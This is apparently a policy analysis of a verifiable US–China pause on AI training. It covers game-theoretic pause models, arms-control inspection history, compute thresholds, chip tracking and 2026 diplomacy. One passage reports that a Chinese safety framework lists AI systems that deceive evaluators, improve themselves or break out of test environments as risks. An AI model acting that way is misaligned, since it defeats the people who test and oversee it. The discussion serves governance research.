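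That check might be difficult. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to struggle to tell safety research from capability research, because much real work mixes the two and companies know more about it than regulators do. It suggests making companies publish their code and results, so that a company that did capability research under the label of safety would be helping its competitors. In a pause, however, publishing useful capability research would also help anyone planning a breakout.

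The leader could also slow the follower before or during an agreement. Gan tests three ways to do this and measures their effect on a leader that pauses alone for as long as it can.

| Change | Catch-up time | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 29% |
| Halve the growth of the follower's research capacity | 13.3 months | 24% |
| Slow the follower's own research by 25% | 13.5 months | 24% |
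| Halve diffusion | 14.9 months | 18% |

Restrictions on chips would mainly affect the follower's own research, while better security against theft and distillation would reduce diffusion. Cutting diffusion has the advantage in this table partly because of the size of the cut. Under the simple catch-up formula, small cuts of the same percentage to own research or diffusion have equal effects when the catch-up time is twice the raw lead. A 10 percent cut to either then adds about 0.6 months.

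American companies might reduce diffusion without new security measures. ChinaTalk points out that holding new models back for six extra months of safety testing would deprive Chinese companies of roughly six months of new models to learn from. This could preserve the real gap between the two countries even if the gap between released models seemed to shrink.

None of these measures requires China's consent, and Gan's model does not account for the follower resenting them. If the measures also convinced Chinese leaders that China would get less than half of the control over AI, they could shorten an agreement by more than the longer catch-up time extended it. In the main example, raising the leader's share from 50 to 55 percent shortens the agreement by eight months.

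### How much depends on the assumptions?

Gan chose the values of survival and control, the shares and the cost of monitoring as illustrations, without data, and small changes to them can greatly affect the result. If control over AI were worth 6 instead of 4, Gan's formulas would require a window of 8.6 months, and the pause would end at about month 12. If control were worth only 2, a successful breakout would be worth no more than a joint pause, so neither country would have a reason to cheat. The disputed question of whether AI has a winner therefore affects the result at least as much as the quality of inspections.

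The model also assumes that overtaking the leader's paused models is valuable even if the leader later moves ahead again. In the main example, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake after 12 months. But even if the leader waited until the planned end of the pause, it would still complete its development first, at month 39.6, because its research is much faster. If all that mattered was finishing first, the follower would gain nothing from a breakout. A temporary lead might be decisive, though, if the follower could use it for a military or cyber attack.

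A higher risk of catastrophe can weaken the agreement. The game assumes a 40 percent risk if both countries race, but Gan's own simulation gives 80 percent. At 80 percent, a leader that restarted after a breakout would recover half of the control over AI but have only a 20 percent chance of surviving. The expected gain is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, less than the extra development cost of 0.6. The leader would rather let the follower win, so its threat to restart isn't credible and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. Safety research during the pause makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the original cost of monitoring, the pause can then hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4, so the countries would need some other way to get through the first six months.

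If the danger is much lower, the pause is worth too little to justify paying for the monitoring it needs. When Gan sets the risk of full-speed development at 25 percent, the threat to restart is credible from the first day, but the countries will pay for enough monitoring only until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

Even when a pause is possible, both countries do better by racing if each expects the other to cheat from the beginning, whatever they have signed. Gan shows that joint restraint can be stable, but not that governments would settle on it. The model also treats each review date separately. Governments that knew the agreement would become unenforceable in month 19 might start preparing to leave well before then, although the hope of repeated renewals could also encourage them to comply.

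In the model, inspectors never raise a false alarm, and everyone believes their reports. Inspections in the model also cost money but reveal no military or commercial secrets, though in practice losing secrets may matter more than the money. Governments would probably accept less monitoring than the model allows if each additional inspection exposed more of their work. Leaked methods could also strengthen the follower's research and so shorten the period that the inspections were meant to protect.

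Some results are less fragile. If full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18, the pause still lasts until month 19.1, almost the same as before. However, a 36-month pause then leaves a 10.3 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 2.3 percent. The window also shrinks over time in every variation that has one, because the only condition for this is that the follower's compute keeps growing. The paper has a single author, and no published reply or independent replication is known.

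## What do past arms-control talks show about leaders, followers and inspection?

In Gan's model, monitoring costs money but reveals no secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that revealing secrets is the bigger problem, because an inspection thorough enough to prove that a country is keeping an agreement may also show its rival where and how to attack. They think this is the main reason governments so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

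### Why not let inspectors in?

Arms races, like wars, are puzzling because both sides could agree on the likely result in advance and save the expense. Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of cheating doesn't by itself explain why they fail to do so. A state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors go wherever they like, so there must be a reason why states don't allow this.

In their model, one state could arm in secret and another tries to catch it. Leaving out a small discount on future payoffs, a deal can deter cheating when:

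(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

The potential cheat spends k on a round of secret work, which has a probability λ of producing a new weapon. Success would gain it G but also reveal the work. If the work fails, the rival still detects it with probability τ. Once discovered in either way, the cheat loses its reward for complying, which can be as large as S, the total the two sides save by avoiding conflict.

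Suppose that conflict would destroy 5 units of value, a new weapon would give the cheating side 20, and each round of work on it uses up 0.2 and has a 10 percent chance of success. The rival then needs at least a 29 percent chance of detecting each failed round. If the chance of success is 20 percent, the rival needs a 70 percent chance of detection.

Satellites and spies sometimes provide enough monitoring by themselves. If they don't, the suspected state has to admit inspectors, but it can't safely give them unlimited access, because beyond some point they learn so much that the inspectors' government would rather attack, or build up its forces, than keep the deal. Suppose this happens once the chance of detection passes 50 percent. If secret work succeeds 10 percent of the time, any chance of detection between 29 and 50 percent would satisfy both sides, but if it succeeds 20 percent of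 the time, none would.

If inspections revealed nothing a rival could use in a conflict, the two states in the model would always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because complete access would be possible and have almost no drawbacks. The model also suggests that refusing to admit inspectors is poor evidence of cheating. Without a deal, a state's rival already assumes it is arming, so the state keeps inspectors out to protect itself in a future conflict rather than to hide that it is arming.

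### Iraq, warships and missile factories

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example. After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors searched the country for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing the inspectors. Recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings show his officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. They had good reason to worry, because the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow Saddam, the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. American officials generally took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

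Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but not their armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought inspections unnecessary because spies and newspapers would report any new one. Aircraft were harder to monitor because factories could switch from civilian to military production. Inspectors could have checked for this, as they had in Germany after the First World War, but Britain refused to admit them. Its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and its ministers feared that if inspectors revealed this, France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. The United States worried that Japan would learn how weak American defenses in the Philippines were.

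The Admiralty may have been too confident. After the treaties lapsed, Japan built two battleships with 18-inch guns, and American intelligence thought they had 16-inch guns for most of the Second World War.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles between the United States and the Soviet Union, the INF Treaty, limited what inspectors could see. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, American negotiators demanded inspections anywhere at any time. Their colleagues later realised that this would let Soviet inspectors into American stealth and radar plants. The final treaty allowed permanent monitoring outside one missile plant in each country. The Soviet plant made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, which had identical first stages, so American engineers developed an X-ray scanner that could tell them apart without revealing the SS-25's design. The Soviets were still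 nervous, and Coe and Vaynman report that they later complained about images several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they study account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That share shows that these arms races matter, but not that fear of inspection caused 40 percent of the spending.

### Is inspection really the obstacle?

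Some scholars, including Weisiger (2024) in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argue that this explanation should begin with why rivals negotiate at all. IPG-Journal's *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle*, a German article on AI weapons, calls lack of political will the greater obstacle. It points out that New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, never opened either arsenal completely. The two governments exchanged some data, allowed some inspections and accepted the remaining uncertainty.

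The INF Treaty partly supports this objection. The X-ray scanner helped, but Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power in 1985, and his ministers decided that the generals were using secrecy to hide incompetence. When the Politburo discussed inspections of the army, the chief of the general staff objected that the Americans would "see all that shame". Coe and Vaynman treat the ministers' change of mind as evidence that inspections now seemed less dangerous. But if the danger depends on who is in power, it can't explain an agreement independently of politics.

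Many historians blame domestic opposition for failed talks. Coe and Vaynman respond that if inspections carried no risk of exposing sensitive information, a government could accept as much inspection as its most suspicious politicians wanted. But their evidence also includes cases in which American officials proposed inspections they would not have accepted at home, expecting the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame. A dispute over inspections therefore doesn't prove that either side wanted an agreement.

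### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had about nine. In June its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mining onwards, and inspect the rest. No country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the controls were working.

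Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report based on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the plan never took effect.

The order of steps mattered because Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium deposits and laboratories while the United States still had its bombs. The Americans would still have known how to make more after destroying them. Soviet leaders also expected the authority to have a pro-American majority. But many historians doubt that better terms would have changed the result, because Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945. The first Soviet reactor started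 up five days before the December vote. Others emphasise American reluctance. Truman told Baruch not to throw away America's gun until the rest of the world was unable to arm against the United States.

### The naval ratios, 1922

Britain had the largest navy after the First World War, and the United States had the money and the shipbuilding programme to overtake it. Japan came third. At a conference in Washington, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that the powers scrap many of their large warships, stop building new ones for ten years and keep their fleets at a fixed ratio. The final treaty limited the total tonnage of these ships in a ratio of 5 each for the United States and Britain, 3 for Japan, and 1.75 each for France and Italy.

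Japanese naval planners had asked for 70 percent of the American tonnage, not 60. They believed that an attacking fleet needed to be about 50 percent stronger than the defending fleet. At 70 percent, the American fleet would be 43 percent stronger than Japan's, and at 60 percent it would be 67 percent stronger. Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the lower figure anyway. American codebreakers knew he would because they had been reading Tokyo's telegrams.

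Historians usually explain Katō's decision to accept the ratio by the alternative, a building race that he did not think Japan could win against a much richer country. The navy was already taking almost a third of Japan's state budget. He also obtained a promise that the United States would not build new fortifications in the Philippines or Guam, which left the Japanese navy strong in its own waters. Many Japanese officers continued to resent the ratio, and in December 1934 Japan announced that it would leave the treaty.

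### Three inspections or seven, 1963

By the early 1960s the United States had more warheads than the Soviet Union and far more experience of testing them underground. Both governments said they wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site (Daley, *Proving the Negative*, War on the Rocks, 2026). The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven.

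Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government was prepared to accept, not a scientific finding. The Soviet Union said that compulsory inspections would be espionage, and an American paper from 1963 accepted that the Soviet fear was military, since inspectors might find targets for a nuclear strike. In Washington, opponents of a test ban pointed out that a bomb set off in a large underground cavity would shake the ground less. Daley, relying on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, says the effect was real, but that using it to cheat depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of the ban assumed that cheating would be easy, while supporters assumed it would be hard.

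In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect explosions from a distance. Underground tests continued. China and France, which were far behind and wanted to develop their own weapons, refused to sign, and the Chinese government called the treaty a fraud designed to protect a nuclear monopoly.

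### Missiles and missile defences, 1964 to 1972

In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with inspections on each other's territory. The United States had about four times as many intercontinental missiles at the time. The Soviets rejected both the inspections and the freeze, which would have left them behind in numbers. American officials privately decided that they didn't want Soviet inspectors in American factories either.

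Eight years later, the two countries signed the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). One froze the number of missile launchers, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side to two defensive sites with 100 interceptors each. By then the Soviet Union had more launchers than the United States but fewer than half as many warheads. Neither agreement provided for inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to satellites, which let each side count the other's launchers but not the missiles stored in buildings. The negotiators therefore limited launchers.

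Satellites can't be the whole explanation, because American satellites had already helped to disprove the missile gap in 1961, three years before the freeze failed. By 1972 the satellites were better, but the Soviet Union had also caught up. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) adds that governments can want disarmament, stability and military advantage at the same time, and finds all three aims in President Nixon's handling of the ABM Treaty. The Soviet Union was building launchers quickly, so a freeze would slow it more than the United States. Cameron's *What History Can Teach* (2020) emphasises the two countries' shared interest in protecting their joint dominance from everyone else.

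### Do followers refuse second place?

The table shows the four negotiations and the related cases above.

| Negotiation | Balance of power | Monitoring needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval ratios, 1922 | Japan behind | Spies and newspapers | Agreement, until Japan left |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | American monopoly | Inspectors with very wide access | None |
| Ban on all tests, 1963 | Soviet Union behind | Some inspections | None |
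| Ban on tests above ground and under water, 1963 | Soviet Union behind | Detection from a distance | Agreement, without China and France |
| Missile freeze, 1964 | Soviet Union far behind | Inspectors in factories | None |
| SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972 | Roughly level | Satellites | Agreement |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–83 | Roughly level overall | Inspections anywhere | None |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Roughly level overall | Limited inspections | Agreement |

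The Soviet Union in 1946 and 1964, and China and France in 1963, fit the claim that followers refuse limits that would keep them behind. But Japan accepted such a limit in 1922, and more than 180 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which allows only five countries to have nuclear weapons. Most of those states were never in the race, though, and many received security guarantees or help with nuclear power. Even the Soviet Union was willing in 1963 to discuss ending all nuclear tests while it was behind.

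The followers may have chosen differently because they expected different things to happen without a deal. Katō thought Japan would fall further behind. Stalin expected to get the bomb, and did in 1949. Soviet missile forces also caught up within a few years of the failed freeze. By the same reasoning, China's decision on a chip freeze would depend on what it expects to happen without one. Japan's departure suggests that even a follower that signs may leave once its government no longer accepts the reasons for signing.

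### Does parity help?

The contrast between 1964 and 1972 is the best evidence that rough parity makes agreement easier. The United States and the Soviet Union discussed similar limits both times, but agreed only in 1972, after the Soviet Union, the follower, had caught up. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, when it no longer had an equal, which also fits this pattern.

But the powers reached agreements without parity in 1922 and August 1963, and failed to agree on intermediate-range missiles in 1983 despite having it. The United States and the Soviet Union each added thousands of warheads after SALT I, even though they were roughly level. Parity was also partly a matter of presentation. In 1972 the Soviet government could tell its public that it was ahead in launchers, and the US government could say that it was ahead in warheads.

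Nuclear parity also made small violations matter less, which may not be true of parity in AI. A country that secretly added 50 missiles to a force of more than a thousand would have gained very little, because its rival could still destroy it. Coe and Vaynman similarly say that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero. In Gan's model of an AI pause, near equals need more monitoring, because a small secret advance can put one of them ahead. Daley also warns that some nuclear agreements depended on each side accepting that it was vulnerable, whereas a lasting monopoly on advanced AI might leave no comparable reason for restraint.

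The outcomes of the eight cases match the kind of monitoring more closely than the balance of power. All three agreements that needed no inspectors succeeded, and the only success with inspectors came after engineers had narrowed what the inspectors would see. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because Coe and Vaynman chose most of these cases to illustrate their theory, and the Soviet Union and the United States appear in seven of the eight. Between 1964 and 1972, the satellites also improved, the Soviet Union caught up and a new American president took office, so comparing two negotiations cannot separate the three effects.

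The same history can support opposite conclusions. The foreword to *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026), from an American think tank critical of arms control, presents the past century as a series of agreements that disadvantaged the United States. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) uses arms-control datasets to measure how intensive verification has been, which makes it harder to pick only convenient examples. Still, a dataset of signed treaties would leave out talks like those of 1946 and 1964.

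### What could inspectors learn about AI?

Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests asking how much access inspectors need and what else they would see. Limits on training compute look fairly promising on access, because large data centres are easier to find than laboratories and private companies run most large data centres. But the same chips can serve ordinary customers, intelligence agencies and the army. Daley places AI compute between missile silos, which satellites can count, and biotechnology, where the same tank can produce beer, vaccines or weapons. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic. Their chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues places AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are so alike that monitoring would require access to military and economic secrets.

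Inspection would mainly put the leader's models and methods at risk. An inspector who visited a missile factory could describe a missile but could not leave with one. A trained AI model is easier to take because it is a file of numbers, called weights, that can be copied. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights would fit on a one-terabyte portable drive. Algorithms are even easier to take, since a researcher may be able to remember the important idea. A leak of either would help the follower catch up.

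The follower would mainly risk revealing its weakness. Outside estimates of Huawei's chip production differ by a factor of four, and an honest Chinese declaration would show Washington which was right. American officials could use it to judge how well their export controls were working and where to tighten them. Smuggled chips would be particularly awkward to declare. Khrushchev faced a similar risk because he had boasted about his missiles and inspectors would have found only a handful. Britain's fear of showing how little it had stockpiled suggests that leaders can face this risk too.

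Inspectors would also learn where the chips were. Satellites can already find most very large data centres, so a list of sites would mainly reveal the smaller ones and how many chips each site held. In a crisis, the list could help an attacker decide what to bomb or sabotage. The Soviet Union objected to inspections for this reason in 1963, and China might do so now if it thought it had fewer sites to lose.

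The American and Chinese governments would enter talks with different views of inspections. Coe and Vaynman found that American officials in the Cold War thought their open society put them at a disadvantage, since the Soviet Union could learn a lot about the United States without inspectors. That made the Americans keener on inspections and the Soviets less so. A free press and company announcements also make American AI easier to observe than Chinese AI. But American companies have more valuable models to steal, which may make the United States less keen on inspections than it was during the Cold War.

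NIPP, the think tank that published Dodge's work, argues that counting and capping suits weapons but not a general technology, where the competition is over chips, factories, talent and energy. This objection is weaker against a compute limit, which counts chips, than against a rule about how a model may behave. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) notes that inspectors could tell SS-20 missiles from SS-25s by their neutrons, while a model's weights and code give no outward sign of whether it would escalate a war.

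### How much could hardware hide?

The AI equivalent of the X-ray scanner would be a device that confirms one fact about a data centre and reveals nothing else. Confidential computing is one possible way to build it. A processor handles data in a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't read, then signs an attestation, which is a statement of which program it ran. If both governments approved a program that checks training records against the compute ceiling, a company could run it without showing inspectors its weights or training methods.

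Harack and colleagues call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements. They propose combining simple monitoring devices in ordinary data centres with a jointly trusted data centre that can check records without disclosing them. They also advise governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive sites when possible, so that inspections reveal less. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran similarly allowed close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but no comparable access to military bases. Coe and Vaynman defend this limit as necessary to get an agreement.

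China and the United States would both have to trust the sealed processor, but each might suspect a hidden weakness in the other's design. The company being checked also has the processor in its own building, with plenty of time to tamper with it. An attestation covers only the chips a country has declared.

Attestation would probably help the leader more than the follower. It can protect algorithms and weights by concealing what a chip has computed, but it can't conceal that the chip exists. A country that wants to prove it has no secret data centre must still account for its chips and let others search outside its declared sites. A neutral organisation could keep the list of sites and report only violations. Coe and Vaynman consider this a possible remedy in general, but the CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq gives a weaker country good reason to be suspicious of such an organisation.

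Even a very short answer can reveal more than its sender intended. Daley warns that a long series of attestations could show how often a company runs experiments, and that breakdowns could show how reliable a country's chips are. An analyst could combine these reports with satellite pictures, electricity use, job advertisements and publications. Better AI would make that analysis easier, and governments could store reports now to analyze with later models. Jane Vaynman had already argued more generally in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that technology that improves monitoring can make agreement harder if it also improves espionage.

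Daley thinks these problems can make one another worse. A country that fears espionage releases less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Politicians in the rival country then demand more access, and the fear of espionage grows. One lesson in Panda's *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026) is to avoid planning for the worst case, which would help on both sides. A country won't allow enough monitoring if it assumes every report will reveal a secret, and no amount of monitoring will satisfy a rival that assumes every gap in the data hides a violation.

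Daley suggests measuring how much information a verification system would leak before negotiations begin. Engineers would agree on a possible attacker, test what it could infer from repeated reports, and let the inspected side check what the system had collected and kept. Researchers have done this for six narrow verification tasks, but not for a whole system facing a hostile government. Scientists set a precedent when they spent two decades developing and testing methods that were later used in the monitoring system for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley doesn't think there is that much time for AI, and proposes short rounds of testing by companies, chip makers and government agencies, which each country could begin on its own.

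## What limits have Washington and Beijing been willing to consider?

By the end of November 2026, neither the United States nor China had publicly offered to cap its own training compute. The United States had limited China's compute through chip export controls, while President Trump refused to slow American companies down. China had called for a global organisation to govern AI and had published safety guidance for its developers. In their 2026 talks, the two governments agreed only to hold a dialogue about risks, to set up a channel for reporting incidents and, according to the United States, to keep humans involved in military decisions.

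### What American leaders have said about slowing down

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposes no limit on American AI training. It opens with Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" and directs agencies to remove regulations that hold back AI, speed up the construction of data centres and keep advanced chips from rivals.

In a May 2025 interview, the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well, and he warned of being "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. This is an argument against pausing alone, and a pause that both countries could verify would at least partly answer it.

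On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down, and the heads of several rival companies agreed. When a reporter asked Trump about this the next day, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He accepted the need for some regulation but gave no specifics, and he blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would never happen. A day later he called the idea of an AI takeover "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

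On 24 September, during Chinese leader Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". He claimed that China took the same position and that the Department of Justice was enough of a guardrail (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). No Chinese official is on record as agreeing.

Trump connected the American lead to his refusal most directly two days later. In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he says the United States won't be "putting on brakes" and that it leads by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, which is more than most measurements show. He adds, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He had just said he would rather not "integrate" with China, so he was probably thinking of shared technology rather than inspections. But a president who thinks this way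 would also find it hard to admit Chinese inspectors to American data centres.

Other officials were less dismissive. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, called Amodei's proposals "pretty sensible" and said that giving independent observers access to models could set an example for the industry, according to The Business Times' *‘Whoever wins AI wins’*. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" but worried about America losing its edge. Neither suggested limiting compute.

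### A compute limit without consent

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted which advanced AI chips China may buy, and it can change these export controls at any time.

Washington has often changed its export controls on AI chips. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and a few months later it allowed them again. In January 2026 it opened the way for sales of the more powerful H200, and in November it extended the controls to rented chips.

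The November rule came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which says the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions (BIS 2026). *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that chips rented in such data centres could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk's estimate is somewhat lower, at about a fifth.

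The rule sets its threshold in units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the threshold of 12 million works out as:

990 × 16 = 15,840 TPP per chip

12,000,000 / 15,840 = about 758 chips

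At 50 percent utilisation, 758 H100s would take about a month to complete a training run of 1e24 FLOP. They could repeat DeepSeek V3's run of 3e24 FLOP in three months, but a run of 5e26 FLOP would take more than 40 years. The threshold therefore limits the speed of training, which makes the largest runs impractical on rented chips without forbidding a run of any particular size.

The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that officials will apply the threshold to each data centre, or to a group of linked data centres that share work. Several unlinked sites could each stay below the threshold and together serve many customers or run many small experiments, but they would be poorly suited to one large training run. The rule can also apply to chips that a foreign data centre already owns, if it later rents them to Chinese companies.

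A supplier above the threshold needs a licence, so the rule doesn't ban such sales outright. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that existing operators have 90 days to obtain one and that the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. But the rule covers foreign customers who train models on behalf of Chinese companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Otherwise, a Chinese developer could have hired a go-between to avoid the rule.

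Suppose rented compute made up a quarter of China's total and the rule removed all of it. If the estimated American advantage of 16 to 1 includes rented chips, it would grow to about 21 to 1. A joint freeze would keep it at 16 to 1. A leader that cared only about its relative position would therefore prefer export controls to a freeze, for as long as the controls worked.

Trump has acknowledged the main weakness of export controls. At a press conference on 20 November, he said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and could accept selling none, but that China would then make its own, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If Chinese production grew quickly, the United States would eventually need China's consent to limit Chinese compute. The controls may speed up that growth by giving Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei.

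The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside the export regulations, and it had supported a bill to extend its authority. The November rule formally cancelled its predecessor, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had published in January 2025 and which was never enforced. Given this record, Chinese planners have to assume that the limit on their compute could tighten or loosen from one year to the next.

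### Chip tracking and the unwanted H200s

Enforcing the November rule will produce some of the records that an international agreement would need. Suppliers must find out who owns a data centre's customers, and Katten notes that if the data centre refuses to provide the information, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies that receive chips there are exempt but must report every month. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres in the country will have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use.

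All of this would help someone count the world's chips, but the American reports go only to Washington, and nobody collects similar information about American data centres for Beijing.

China objected to chip tracking before it became compulsory. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20 chip. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, and to claims that Nvidia's chips could be located and switched off remotely. Nvidia said its chips had no such back doors.

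A chip that reports its location is a cheap way to maintain a registry and an obvious tool for verifying a compute limit. China objected to a version in which only the United States would receive the reports. That objection doesn't show whether China would also refuse a system that tracked American chips as well, or one that sent the reports to an organisation both countries trusted. Neither government has publicly proposed such an arrangement. The longer American officials use tracking to enforce export controls, the harder it may be to persuade China that the same device could serve a different purpose.

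Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China has also ordered few of the H200s that the United States was prepared to sell it. If Beijing is holding back to protect its own chip industry, it is giving up compute now to avoid depending on a supplier that could cut it off later. That makes sense for a country that is behind but expects its own factories to improve, and would be strange for one that expected to fall further behind and wanted every available chip.

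Another possible explanation for the reported low orders is that some Chinese companies had less need of H200s because they were using better chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more powerful than the H200 and barred from export to China. His claim is unconfirmed, and the evidence that orders were low comes largely from an American official who wanted to show that the controls were working.

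### What China has proposed

In July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. President Xi Jinping repeated the proposal that November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*, he said the organisation could set rules and make AI a "public good", and Chinese officials suggested basing it in Shanghai. The United States has rejected attempts to regulate AI through international bodies.

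*Trump ignora llamados a frenar la IA*, an article on the small Spanish-language news site Mejor Informado, reports that Xi made a similar appeal to the BRICS countries in September 2026. He encouraged them to share open-source AI and mentioned a global pact on AI governance.

These proposals would suit a country that is behind in AI, because open models and shared research help the technology spread faster, and a new organisation in Shanghai would give China more influence over the rules. But China might have other reasons for making them, since its companies compete abroad with open-weight models and many developing countries want access to AI. None of the reports mentions data-centre inspections or a ceiling on training.

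China replied briefly to the calls for pacing on 14 September 2026, when a Reuters reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about slowing down AI and about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. A spokesman answered that threat narratives, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. In an interview with The Indian Express, the technology analyst Poe Zhao interpreted this as a response to Amodei's framing rather than a position on slowing down. Amodei's essay had combined pacing with blocking chip sales to China, so accepting his proposal would have meant helping to preserve the American lead.

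The Chinese authorities see some of the same dangers in AI that worry American developers. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, lists as risks AI systems that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. On 1 September the internet regulator also called for vigilance about frontier models that escape such environments.

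The framework asks developers to check safety during training, but it is guidance that companies may legally ignore. Zhao explains that China's binding rules mostly apply to companies that offer AI services to the public. Regulators can inspect these companies' training data and algorithms and may require a security assessment before launch. No outside evaluator has a continuing right to be present while a company trains a model. A developer that trained a dangerous model but never released it to the public could avoid many of these duties.

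A verified compute limit would be a new kind of rule for China because it would apply before anyone offers a service. It would be new for the United States for the same reason, so its novelty doesn't explain why either country would be more reluctant than the other.

Chinese scholars have been more specific than officials about how they see American motives. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Cui Fan of the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing suggests that the United States wants the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. Global Times is state-run, so its choice of experts shows which arguments the authorities are happy to see in print, though publication there doesn't make Cui's analysis government policy.

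### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before the end of November. At the first meeting, in Beijing in May, they agreed to create a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists better communication on AI risks among the results of the May and September meetings, but the specific commitments on AI came in September.

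Officials prepared those commitments in New York the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. Their talks on trade and the economy also covered AI, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive. The officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving each other early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Bessent, who led the American side, wanted to discuss uncontrollable AI agents and attacks by non-state groups.

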